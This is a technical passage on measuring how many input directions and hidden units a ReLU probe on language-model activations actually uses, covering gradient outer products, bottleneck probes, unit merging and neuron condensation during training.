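WᵀW = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

The probe's output depends on x only through Wx, so the rank of W is an upper limit on the effective dimension.

In the eight-unit probe, units 1, 2, 3 and 7 contribute 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 along u, and units 4, 5 and 6 contribute 3 along v. The split is 70 to 30 and the participation ratio is 1.7. Both figures depend on arbitrary scaling, so they are not reliable evidence that the second direction matters a good deal. Replacing unit 6 with the rescaled version described earlier, which has weight vector 1,000v, would put over 99.99% of the total on v.

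Multiplying each weight vector by its outgoing weight removes this problem and changes the matrix to Σᵢ aᵢ²wᵢwᵢᵀ. If we leave out unit 7, which never switches on, the total is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 along u and 9 + 9 + 0.01 = 18.01 along v. Now 75% of the combined total is along v, the direction that barely affects the output, because units 4 and 5 enter the matrix at full strength even though they cancel.

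The weights can also contain directions that training never adapted to the task. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) gives the extreme case of a network whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. That layer's WᵀW almost always has the highest possible rank, whatever function the later layers learn.

Singular values are more useful when training has removed the leftover random weights. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with 64 units per layer on a function that depends on five directions in a 20-dimensional input. They used weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. The first layer's singular values reflected the function's low rank, more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

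### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each input coordinate. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and averaging that matrix over the dataset gives the average gradient outer product:

M = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]

For any unit vector z, zᵀMz is the average squared slope of the output along z, so the top eigenvector is the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most. If f depends only on Lx, then by the chain rule every gradient lies in the row space of L, and M has eigenvalue zero in every direction perpendicular to that space. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) points out that the definition works for any differentiable predictor, including GELU probes and probes with several hidden layers.

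For a ReLU probe with one hidden layer, the gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. This means that

M = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼwᵢwⱼᵀ

where rᵢⱼ is the share of examples on which units i and j are both on. The scaled weight matrix contains only the terms with i = j, and it ignores how often a unit is on. That is why the two measures disagree about the example. Units 4, 5 and 6 are always on together, for half of the examples, so they contribute (3 - 3 + 0.1)²/2 = 0.005 along v. Units 1 and 2 are on together for 40% of the examples and contribute 0.4·(-1 - 1)² = 1.6 along u. Unit 3 is on for another 40% and adds 0.4·2² = 1.6. (The slope along u is undefined at s = 0, and standard software sets it to zero.) Unit 7 contributes nothing, so there is no need to remove it by hand.

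| Matrix | Share on u | Share on v | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70% | 30% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weights scaled by outgoing weights, without unit 7 | 25% | 75% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Average gradient outer product | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.003 | 1.002 |
| Outer product of the average gradient | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the result of averaging the gradients before taking the outer product. The slope along u is 2 when s is negative and -2 when s is positive, so it averages to zero, and only the average slope of 0.05 along v remains. Linear regression misses even functions for the same reason. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average gradient equals the weight vector that linear regression would find.

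For a probe with several outputs, the researcher adds up the matrices for each output. With a softmax, they should first subtract each unit's average outgoing weight, as they do for contributions. The gradients should also come from the outputs before the softmax or sigmoid, because these functions flatten when the probe is confident.

### When gradients mislead

Gradients measure how steep a function is, which is not the same as how much it changes the output. Tansley and colleagues give the example

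f(x) = (1/n)·cos(n²x₁) + x₂

With n = 10, the first term stays within 0.1 of zero, but it oscillates so quickly that its average squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for the second term. As a result, x₁ accounts for 98% of the total in M, although the function is almost equal to x₂. A probe that has fitted noise with many small, sharp bends could have the same problem.

The effect of a slope also depends on how much the inputs vary in that direction, so even a steep slope has little effect if they hardly vary. Replacing M with Σ^½MΣ^½, where Σ is the input covariance matrix, corrects for this by measuring slopes per standard deviation. This correction can be large for language models. Li and Subramani found activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such outliers, one or two principal components could account for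 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, yet probes still read grammatical features accurately. The directions with the most variance can therefore differ greatly from the ones a probe needs.

Even an untrained ReLU probe can seem low-dimensional by this measure. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, each unit has a linear part, and these parts add up to a function with the same gradient everywhere. If the probe has random weights and no biases, and its inputs are symmetric around zero, this shared gradient accounts for about half of the eigenvalue total. The stable rank is then at most about 2 and the participation ratio is below about 4, even with hundreds of units. A participation ratio of 3 is therefore not evidence that training has found three directions. Measuring an untrained copy of the probe gives a baseline for what to expect by chance. Subtracting the average gradient from each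 gradient before taking outer products removes the linear part. The count is worth reporting both with and without this subtraction, since a trained probe's linear part may be a real feature.

In many trained networks, the weights and gradients match more closely than they do in the eight-unit example. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to some power of M after training. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that the cosine similarity between the two matrices is typically high but below 1, and depends on the data, the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure.

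One exception is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. The weights give a participation ratio of 2, the gradients give 1.6, and no power of M is proportional to WᵀW. Tansley and colleagues note that adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero makes M and WᵀW proportional without changing the output. Agreement between the two matrices is therefore weak evidence that either gives the right count.

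Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, built a case where the two measures almost completely disagree. They trained a ten-unit network to compute 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all the training examples were the point (1, 1, 0, 0), and only about one in 100,000 came from a wider range of inputs. At the common point, the output changes with x₁ and x₂ but not with x₃ or x₄, so the gradients pointed along the first two coordinates. But x₃x₄ has the larger coefficient, and with weight decay it accounted for most of the weights. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068.

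In this network, a researcher who looked only at M would overlook directions that matter on rare inputs. A similar problem can arise with a probe if one class is much rarer than the others. Calculating M separately for each class, and for any other kind of data where the probe will be used, solves this.

### Bottleneck probes

A third method trains a new probe of the form

f(x) = g(Πx)

where Π is a matrix with k rows and g is a network with a hidden layer. The probe can then use only k directions, but it can combine them in complicated ways. The researcher increases k until performance comes within a chosen tolerance α of the unrestricted probe's:

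S(unrestricted probe) - S(probe with k directions) ≤ α

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, applied this method to ELMo and to BERT, an early language model whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. They tried every k from 1 to 32, then powers of two, and trained Π together with a hidden layer as wide as the input. They measured performance as accuracy on held-out text, with a tolerance of five percentage points.

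For BERT, distinguishing 45 parts of speech took between 4 and 10 directions, depending on the layer. Naming the grammatical relationship between two words took 5 or 6. As a control, the researchers also gave words arbitrary labels, and the part-of-speech version of this task took between 26 and 256 directions. A few directions in BERT's activations are therefore not enough to fit every labelling. In the first layer, an untrained BERT needed 14 directions, compared with 5 for the trained model, and its accuracy was lower.

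The results differed for a third task, finding which word another word depends on. The real task needed 13 to 20 directions, while its control needed only 7 to 12. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that this control was too easy because it had only three distinct labels.

A few directions were enough for the probe to stay within the tolerance, but when it had to use a selection of BERT's individual neurons instead, it needed more than half of them. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and never put any back, so a smaller selection may also be enough. They also tested whether BERT itself used the directions. Removing a four-dimensional space for nouns from its last layer made it worse at choosing between "author" and "authors", but had little effect on its choice of verb forms. Removing a three-dimensional space for verbs made it worse at choosing verb forms, but had little effect on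 its choice of nouns.

A bottleneck count measures how many directions the task requires, but an existing probe may use more. To count those, the researcher can train the bottleneck probe to reproduce the existing probe's outputs instead of the labels. Held-out data is essential because even a single random direction usually gives every training example a different position, so a wide enough hidden layer could memorise all the labels from that one coordinate. In the eight-unit example, one direction is enough to reproduce every answer.

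### Using gradients to choose the directions

Another option is to take the directions from the gradients of a first predictor and train a second one on those directions alone. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that this can work even when the first predictor is inaccurate. They studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between examples, on inputs with each coordinate equal to 1 or -1. The target was a polynomial in a few unknown directions.

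Learning a degree-4 polynomial accurately with this method takes on the order of d⁴ examples, where d is the number of input coordinates. If the polynomial's terms of degree 2 or less involve all the relevant directions, slightly more than d² examples are enough to recover those directions from M. With 100 coordinates, these counts are about a hundred million and somewhat more than ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. The proof also requires that no single coordinate dominates the directions, and it does not cover trained ReLU probes.

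Reducing the number of directions makes the second stage much easier. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) cites the standard rates for smooth functions. With n examples, the best guaranteed squared error shrinks as n^(-2s/(2s+d)), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of input dimensions. If the function depends on only r directions, r replaces d. For s = 1 and r = 1, ten times as much data reduces this error by a factor of about 4.6. If the function depends on all 4,096 coordinates of a Mistral-7B activation, the same increase in data reduces it by about 0.1%. These rates are for the hardest functions of each kind, so real probes can do much better.

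*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applies a repeated version of this idea to language models. The probe alternates between fitting a kernel predictor and using its M to rescale the inputs, then takes the top eigenvectors of M as directions for the concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, using the best single layer, it beat linear and logistic regression by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on three of four hallucination tests, and did 1.2 points worse than logistic regression on the fourth. Two of the three gains were smaller than the reported variation between data splits. The researchers chose how many eigenvectors to keep, so their results don't show how many directions each concept needs.

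*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses only one direction per layer. It projects the activation of a prompt's last token onto a direction from this method and trains a linear model on the resulting number, using at most 100 prompts. It reports reliable detection on average across 11 tasks. However, a linear model of a single number can't detect a feature that depends on how far that number is from the middle of its range, so a failure in this test would not rule out a one-dimensional feature.

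### Fitting a quadratic form

For distance-like features, a researcher can fit the function

q(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c

to the probe's outputs, where A is a symmetric matrix. Each eigenvector of A with a nonzero eigenvalue is a direction along which the output curves. A negative eigenvalue means that the output curves downwards on both sides, as in the eight-unit probe, and a positive one means that it curves upwards. The linear part b adds one more direction if it lies outside the space of those eigenvectors. The average gradient outer product doesn't preserve these signs. For inputs centred on zero it equals 4AΣA + bbᵀ, which is the same if A changes sign.

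On the ten examples, the best quadratic fit has an eigenvalue of -0.86 along u. This fit explains 92% of the variance in the probe's output and classifies every example correctly, even though a quadratic can't reproduce the sharp corner in -2|s|. The data can't determine the eigenvalue along v, because t is always 1 or -1, so t² is constant. A small penalty on the size of A sets that eigenvalue to zero.

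The Othello colour rule has the same ambiguity. With p and r defined as before, the colour is p·r = (p + r)²/4 - (p - r)²/4, which has two directions with eigenvalues of opposite sign. But p² and r² are always 1, so (p + r)²/2 - 1 equals p·r for all four combinations of p and r and has only one direction. It makes sense to choose the form that fits with the fewest directions, and to test it on inputs that vary more.

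The main practical problem is the size of A. With 4,096 input coordinates, it has about 8.4 million separate entries, so the researcher has to reduce the input's dimension first or limit A to a few directions. A narrow probe whose hidden units compute (w·x)² limits A in this way, because the rank of A can't exceed the probe's width. Another problem is that some features have no quadratic part. For example, the product of three independent coordinates that are each 1 or -1 gives A = 0 and b = 0, even though its gradients span all three directions.

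### Rebuilding the eight-unit probe

Knowing which units and directions matter, the researcher can build a smaller probe from the original weights:

1. Move constant units, here unit 8, into the output bias.
2. Delete units that never switch on, here unit 7.
3. Merge units that share a boundary and face the same way. This combines unit 1 with unit 2, and unit 4 with units 5 and 6.

The result has three hidden units and 13 parameters instead of 33:

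f(x) = 3 - 2·ReLU(s) - 2·ReLU(-s) + 0.1·ReLU(t)

The smaller probe reproduces the original output exactly on all ten examples. Dropping the last unit as well leaves only the two units that read u, and the largest error is then 0.1. No answer changes, because the original output is always at least 0.9 from zero. Raising the output bias by 0.05, the dropped unit's average contribution, halves the largest error.

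Units in a trained probe rarely share a boundary exactly, but approximate merging is possible when their outgoing weights have the same sign. The merged unit has

w = Σᵢ |aᵢ|wᵢ and b = Σᵢ |aᵢ|bᵢ

with an outgoing weight of 1 or -1, matching the original sign. On any example where all the original units are on, it contributes exactly their total, and where all are off it contributes zero. Errors arise only on examples that lie between the boundaries. If the outgoing weights have different signs, the combined value can be negative on examples where the original units are on, and a single ReLU would wrongly turn it into zero.

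*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) analyses ReLU networks trained with weight decay on inputs that are all perpendicular to one another. In this setting, any network that minimises the penalised loss can be merged into an equivalent one with at most two active units, one for each sign of outgoing weight. Real activations are not perpendicular, so researchers can't assume that a trained probe will reduce to so few units.

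After merging, the researcher can use linear regression to refit the outgoing weights and output bias to the original probe's outputs. The refit is quick and cannot increase the average squared error on the fitting data.

### Testing the smaller probe

A smaller probe is acceptable if it gives nearly the same outputs as the original on examples that played no part in building it. A useful measure is the relative error:

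relative error = E[(f_small(x) - f(x))²] / Var(f)

The numerator is the behavioural loss from the discussion of equivalent networks. For the two-unit probe, the relative error is 0.2%, or 0.1% with the adjusted bias. The researcher should also report the largest difference and the share of answers that change, because the average can be tiny even when a few errors are serious.

Repeating the comparison on shifted data, such as text on other topics or in another style, can show that units that seemed unnecessary do affect the output. In the original eight-unit probe, unit 7 makes the output positive again once s exceeds about 8.5, whereas the two-unit probe's output keeps falling. The weak v unit also makes the original output positive at s = 2 when t is above 10. The two-unit probe is therefore a good replacement only for inputs in roughly the original range.

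Researchers can run a similar test on the directions before merging any units. They keep each input's position along the chosen directions, replace the rest of the input with its average, and run the original probe. Keeping only u changes the output by at most 0.1. Keeping only v, the top direction of the scaled weight matrix, gives an output of 3 or 3.1 on every example, so the probe classifies them all as positive and its accuracy falls to 60%.

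Retraining at smaller widths gives separate evidence about the number of units. On the ten examples, a probe with no hidden units can only give the same answer every time, which scores 60%. A probe with one ReLU unit can do no better than a single flat cut, which scores 80%, and a probe with two units can reach 100%.

In *More than Correlation*, the error of the location probes soon levelled off as the probes got wider, and the pattern was similar at every layer of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two language models with under two billion parameters. Adding layers to the probe also helped at first, but the gain beyond three layers was negligible. These results suggest that modest probes can extract most of the available location information, but the experiments varied the number of units and layers in the probe and did not count the directions it used.

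Narrow probes can be hard to train even when good weights exist. For example, both units in a two-unit probe may start on the same side of the data and never learn to cover the other side. A poor result at a small width is therefore a reason to retrain from different starting weights. Starting from the merged probe's weights is a particularly useful check, because those weights already work.

### Directions and effective parameters

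Some researchers use "effective" size for a different quantity, the number of parameters that influence a network's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues define it by asking how much the parameters can change while the outputs stay nearly the same. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose behavioural loss is below ε. Then

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

effective parameter count = 2λ(ε)

In a simple case, changing each of N parameters increases the loss in proportion to the square of the change. The volume is then proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ is N/2 and the effective parameter count is N. Parameters that can change without affecting the outputs add nothing to the count. The count can also depend on ε. If a single parameter w produces a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c, the count is close to 1 when ε is tiny but close to 1/2 when ε is larger and the w⁴ term dominates.

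The effective parameter count measures something quite different from the number of directions. A linear probe on Mistral-7B has an effective dimension of one, but if its inputs vary in every direction, changing any of its 4,097 parameters changes its outputs, so its effective parameter count is 4,097. If the inputs to a 256-unit probe don't vary in some direction, each hidden unit's weight in that direction is free. This removes up to 256 effective parameters but doesn't necessarily change how many directions the probe's output depends on across the data.

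## When training puts many units on few directions

Before training, a probe's weight vectors point in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to one another in a space of thousands of dimensions. If many units in the trained probe share a direction, they must have aligned during training. Researchers call this condensation. Whether it happens depends on the size of the starting weights, the number of examples, the use of weight decay and the length of training. Two probes with the same width and accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many distinct directions their units point in.

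### Small starting weights: turning before growing

In very small steps and with squared error, gradient descent changes a hidden unit as follows (leaving out biases and constant factors):

dw/dt = a·D(w)

da/dt = w·D(w)

D(w) is the average of the error times x over the dataset, counting only the examples on which the unit is on. The error is the label minus the probe's output.

The change in w has a part that turns the vector and a part that changes its length:

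turning speed = (|a| / ‖w‖) × size of D(w) perpendicular to w

change in length = a × component of D(w) along w

Halving both a and w leaves a unit's turning speed unchanged but halves the rate at which its length changes. A tiny unit therefore turns as quickly as a large one but grows much more slowly. Because growth is roughly exponential, smaller starting weights delay the growth phase without changing how long the turning takes.

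While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the error nearly equals the label. D(w) then depends only on the data and on which examples switch the unit on, so the units don't affect one another. A unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the positive examples that switch it on and away from the negative ones, and a unit with a negative outgoing weight does the reverse.

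Suppose a wide probe without biases starts with tiny weights and is trained on the ten examples from the eight-unit probe, with labels 1 and -1. The table gives the sum of label times x for a unit facing between u and v. The other three quadrants are mirror images of this one.

| Angle between w and u | Sum over the active examples |
|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | -2u + v |
| 45° to 63° | -4u + 3v |
| 63° to 90° | v |

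A unit with a negative outgoing weight turns away from these vectors, and so towards u, from any angle in the table. By symmetry, all such units end up pointing along u or -u, unless they start exactly on the v axis. Units 1, 2 and 3 are arranged this way. Units with positive outgoing weights turn towards v or -v. Because t is always 1 or -1, these units add only a constant on these examples if v and -v have equal total weight. Once aligned, the units on u grow at twice the rate of those on v, because the sum's component along the unit's direction is -2 at u and 1 at v.

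### One shared direction

Many units can pick up the same direction in a single gradient step. A ReLU unit is on for about half of all inputs, so D(w) equals g/2 plus a remainder, where g is the average of label times x over the whole dataset and is the same for every unit. A step of size η therefore adds η·a·g/2 to each weight vector, which gives the hidden layer one new shared direction. The remainder is exactly zero if the inputs are symmetric around zero and the label is an odd function.

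For inputs centred on zero, g is the covariance between the inputs and the label. As with linear regression, it is zero when the label is an even function of symmetric inputs. The first step then gives the units no shared direction, and they can align with the axis only through the remainder, as in the table above. A wide probe therefore condenses less easily onto a distance-like feature than onto a linear one.

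*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) cites earlier proofs that the gradient is approximately rank one when the network is scaled so that its units can turn appreciably, and that learning several directions takes many more samples than learning one. *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) analyses an idealised case with an infinitely wide hidden layer, unlimited data and a target that depends on a single direction. Both layers train together, and a parameter sets their relative speed. If the outgoing weights train much faster, they can fit the data before the incoming weights have turned.

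### The fifty-unit experiment

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, followed both phases in a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 50 hidden units, and all its starting weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one millionth. After the researchers subtracted the average image from every image, inner products were usually positive between images of the same digit and negative between images of different digits.

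At the start, every unit was almost perpendicular to the sum of each digit's images. By about 2,000 iterations, units with positive outgoing weights had aligned well with one digit's sum, and units with negative outgoing weights had aligned well with the other's. The weights began to grow only after about 3,000 iterations, and the loss fell as they grew. Alignment then weakened somewhat. The researchers suspect this was because a few images did not fit the inner-product pattern, so the units had to adjust to them.

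The stable rank of the weight matrix fell below 2 and ended close to 1. After centring, the two summed images pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the two groups of units lay on almost the same axis. The groups had outgoing weights of opposite signs, so the 50 units together acted as a nearly linear readout, possibly with a bend at the boundary.

Min and colleagues also proved that this happens when the inner-product pattern holds for every pair of examples. Each unit then ends up active for all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or the reverse, or inactive for all of them. If both kinds of active unit are present, the stable rank is at most 2 in the limit of long training. The proof requires extremely small starting weights, below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand examples, ignoring constant factors. In the experiment, alignment occurred with far larger starting weights. The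 two phases did not appear when the researchers trained only the first layer.

Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, proved a related result for regression. When the labels come from a single ReLU unit whose direction correlates with all the training inputs, training from small initial weights brings a network of any width to zero loss and biases it towards weights of the lowest possible rank.

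### How many examples it takes

Even with small starting weights, units will not gather on a few directions if the data pull them in too many. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies how the number of possible alignment directions depends on the number of examples, n, and the number of input coordinates, d.

With n examples, D(w) differs from its population average by an error of order √(d·log n / n). Once n exceeds a multiple of d·log d, every direction on which units can settle is close to one that the population average would give. When the inputs are symmetric and the labels come from a linear function or a single unit, there are only one or two such population directions. The researchers conjecture that there are also few when a small network generates the labels. Early alignment then gathers the units into a few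 clusters. In experiments these clusters mostly persist, so the wide network stays equivalent to a narrow one throughout training.

The guarantee fails when n is at most d. In the extreme case, where all the examples are perpendicular to one another, turning a unit towards one example doesn't affect whether the others activate it, so different subsets of examples lead to different directions. There are on the order of 2ⁿ possible directions, or about a million for 20 examples. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that a network with at least n units, but far fewer than 2ⁿ, would still use many directions at the end of training. An earlier proof gives an effective width of two for networks with about 2ⁿ units or more. The analysis of weight decay described earlier also found that the best networks for perpendicular inputs need at most two active units, so such a solution can exist without ordinary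 training reaching it.

For one kind of data, Boursier and Flammarion could follow training to the end. The labels were a linear function plus noise, the inputs were symmetric and stayed away from the function's boundary, and n was at least of order d³·log d. Whatever the width, the network converges to

f(x) = ReLU(β₁·x) - ReLU(-β₂·x)

where β₁ and β₂ are the least-squares fits to the examples on each side of the boundary. Because β₁ and β₂ are nearly equal, this is almost a linear readout. The network has enough units to fit the noise exactly but never does so.

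An experiment tested this with 10,000 hidden units, five input coordinates and less restrictive data. With 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, and only 31% of units had a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value with the least-squares direction. With 5,000 examples, 91% did. The behaviour changed at about 3,000 examples. With ten coordinates, the network stopped fitting the noise at about 10,000 examples, but came close to the least-squares solution only at around 80,000. GELU networks trained with plain gradient descent or Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight) also stopped fitting the noise.

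A few units fail to align in these experiments. Some of them later grow to fit individual examples, which explains why the test error stayed slightly above that of least squares. In a trained probe, such stray directions should have little effect on held-out data, so contribution and ablation tests on that data would rank them low.

### Weight decay as a penalty on bends

In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss. For one hidden unit, leaving out the bias, the penalty is proportional to

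(a² + ‖w‖²) / 2 = |a|·‖w‖ + (|a| - ‖w‖)² / 2

Rescaling a unit can always make |a| = ‖w‖, which makes the last term zero, without changing the unit's contribution or |a|·‖w‖. The lowest penalty for a unit is therefore |a|·‖w‖, the size of its kink. The lowest penalty for the whole hidden layer is the sum of |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖.

Splitting a unit into two parallel duplicates with outgoing weights of the same sign leaves the total penalty unchanged, because their kinks add up to the original kink. Weight decay therefore does not push duplicates to merge. But it does shrink a cancelling pair, which adds the size of both kinks to the penalty and nothing to the output.

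In the eight-unit probe, the values of |a|·‖w‖ are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 0.1, 4 and 0, which total 14.1. Removing units 4 and 5 lowers the total by 6, and removing unit 7, which never switches on, lowers it by another 4. Merging units 1 and 2 leaves the total unchanged. Minimising the penalty without changing the output on the ten examples would therefore remove the misleading units but could leave any number of duplicates.

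The same formula explains why weight decay can turn units towards each other. Two units that are on for the same examples, and have outgoing weights of the same sign, can be replaced by one with the combined weight vector. By the triangle inequality, this vector is shorter than the sum of the two vectors' lengths unless they are parallel. If each unit has |a|·‖w‖ = 1, merging them lowers the penalty by 29% when they are 90° apart, but by only 0.4% when they are 10° apart. Weight decay therefore has only a weak aligning effect on units whose directions are already close.

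Weight decay should therefore reduce the number of directions more reliably than the number of carrying units. But it can also reduce the number of carrying units, as the L2 penalty did in Dixit and colleagues' digit-recognition networks.

### Large starting weights

Condensation may not happen at all if the starting weights are large, because the probe can then fit the data with very small changes to each unit. Suppose m units have incoming and outgoing weights of size κ, the inputs have length about 1, and training has to change the output by about 1. Moving every weight vector by δ in a helpful direction changes the output by roughly m·κ·δ. The required movement, relative to the vector's length, is

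δ/κ ≈ 1 / (m·κ²)

With 256 units and κ = 1, this is about 0.004, a turn of at most 0.2°. With κ = 1/16, it is about 1, so the units have to turn a long way. Researchers call training in which the units barely move lazy training. The network then behaves almost like a linear model built on its random starting features, which is why theorists also describe it with a fixed matrix called the neural tangent kernel.

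The cosine table of a lazily trained probe looks much like that of an untrained one. The trained probe's output can still vary mostly along one axis, because small changes to many scattered units can add up in that direction. The average gradient outer product can detect this even when it isn't visible in the cosines between weights.

*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* exactly solves the training of a linear network with one hidden layer and finds both regimes in it. Which regime occurs depends on the width, the scale of the output and the learning rate of each layer, as well as the starting size.

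Weight decay can end lazy training, but slowly. Nishiyama and Imaizumi, in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a simpler model, a linear regression whose coefficients are built from products of weights. When the starting scale α is large, the model fits the training data in a time of order 1/α² but stays in the lazy phase until about 2·log(α)/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. It then moves to a sparser solution that generalises better. When the starting weights are small, the model learns slowly and in increments.

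### Weight decay and condensation in three stages

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analysed this transition for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Their networks take a single number as input, start with large weights and are trained with weight decay on all parameters, including biases. A unit's direction is therefore the direction of the pair (w, b), which determines where the unit bends the output and on which side of the bend it is active.

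In the first stage, the network fits the data while its units barely turn. Their proof covers very wide networks with distinct inputs and a range of large starting scales. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit because it constantly shrinks the output, so a small error remains:

e ≈ -λ(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here y is the list of labels, e is the output minus the labels, and K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. This remaining error keeps the units turning. Without weight decay, the error would go to zero, D(w) would too, and the units would stop wherever they were.

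In the second stage, a and w both shrink by a factor of e^(-λt), which reduces K by a factor of e^(-2λt). In response, the remaining error grows by a factor of about e^(2λt), and the pull on each unit's direction becomes stronger. For a fixed error, this pull has at most 4n turning points, so units can gather along only a limited number of directions. The proof assumes that no unit changes which examples switch it on, that a and (w, b) stay comparable in size, and that the pull is still weak compared with weight decay.

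By the third stage, the weights have nearly stopped shrinking, and the target directions move slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that a group of units close enough to one of these directions draws together exponentially fast. The theorem requires each unit's outgoing weight to equal the length of (w, b), the target direction to keep a minimum strength of attraction, and the units to stay active on the same examples. Weight decay helps with the first condition, since the difference between the two squared sizes shrinks as e^(-2λt). Xu and colleagues assume that the other conditions continue to hold, and do not prove that every training run reaches them.

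The main experiment trained 200 units on four points from a target that is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, the training error reached its minimum after 447 updates, when the units' directions were still widely scattered. The weights levelled off at around 16,000 updates. By 80,000 updates, the active units had formed two dominant groups and a weak, nearly constant third group. The error on new points had also fallen by then, long after the training error did.

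A researcher could easily stop training too early, because weight decay alone would have reduced a unit's |a|·‖(w, b)‖ by only 9% after 447 updates, compared with 96% after 16,000.

In comparison runs without weight decay, a network with the same large starting weights fitted quickly but never condensed, while one with small starting weights condensed but fitted more slowly. In tests with three other targets, the units also formed narrow groups, but more groups than the target needed.

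The restriction to a single input coordinate matters for probes because all units then lie on the same axis from the start, and the effective dimension cannot fall. Training instead reduces the number of distinct bends, which is closer to the effective width of Liang and colleagues. The study's only high-dimensional evidence comes from two runs of a two-layer Transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a small arithmetic task. With a weight decay of 0.8, the rows of its query and key matrices aligned and the model did better on combinations left out of training. These rows are not ReLU units, and the theory does not cover them.

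### Prunable and redundant units

In earlier experiments, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied what the extra units do when a network gets wider. Their paper, *Frivolous Units*, distinguishes two kinds of dispensable unit. Prunable units can be ablated without changing the network's answers much. Redundant units have activations that are linear combinations of other units' activations, so they can be removed if the other units' outgoing weights are adjusted.

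The eight-unit probe shows why a redundant unit may not be prunable. Units 4 and 5 are redundant because they have the same activation, but neither can be pruned alone because each offsets the other. Four of the eight units are redundant, since the activations on the ten examples span only four independent patterns. Casper and colleagues describe the general case, in which duplicate units are redundant but cannot be pruned one by one because their outgoing weights are large and opposite.

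One study varied the width of several image classifiers and small networks from a quarter to four times the usual size. It defined prunability as the number of randomly chosen units that could be ablated before 20% of the answers changed. Redundancy was the number of units in a layer minus the number of principal components that explained 95% of the variation in its activations. In an untrained network, doubling the width should double both counts on average. In trained networks, both more than doubled on average, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in a ResNet trained on random labels. The number of remaining, useful units also increased, but less than twofold.

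The networks most similar to a probe had one hidden layer of 32 to 512 ReLU units and were trained on 1,000 examples labelled by a random 32-unit network. With 10,000 input coordinates, the smallest starting weights gave the most redundancy, as early alignment would suggest. Plain stochastic gradient descent also gave more redundancy at that input size than either Adam or stochastic gradient descent with momentum. With 10 coordinates, the size of the starting weights made little difference.

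In larger image classifiers, weight decay, dropout and data augmentation had only modest effects on these trends. These results concern linear dependence between activations, whereas the three-stage analysis concerns alignment between weight vectors, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Units that share a direction but have different biases can have linearly independent activations, and units with three different directions can have dependent ones. The image classifiers also became more redundant with width when they memorised random labels, so redundancy in a wide probe is not evidence that it has learned a real pattern.

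### What to expect from an ordinary probe

Default settings put most probes between the cases that theorists have solved. A common default draws each weight uniformly between -1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the layer. In a probe with 256 units, each incoming weight vector then has a length of about 0.58, while a typical outgoing weight is about 0.036, 16 times smaller. Min and colleagues assume that the two sizes are equal, and Boursier and Flammarion's proof requires the outgoing weight to be at least twice as large as the incoming vector. Under plain gradient descent, the small ratio of outgoing weight to incoming length, |a|/‖w‖, makes the default probe's units turn slowly at first.

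Larger activations also push the probe towards lazy training. If every input is multiplied by 100, a hidden unit's weight vector needs to turn only a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output. Standardising activations before training should therefore make condensation more likely, especially in models whose activations have a few huge coordinates.

Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. In a probe on 4,096 coordinates, default starting weights have a typical size of 0.009. With a learning rate of 0.001, nine steps in a consistent direction move a weight vector by as much as its original length. Adam could therefore change the direction of units' weight vectors early in training, even when plain gradient descent would barely move them. But in experiments by Casper and colleagues, Adam produced less redundancy than plain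 gradient descent, so its overall effect is uncertain.

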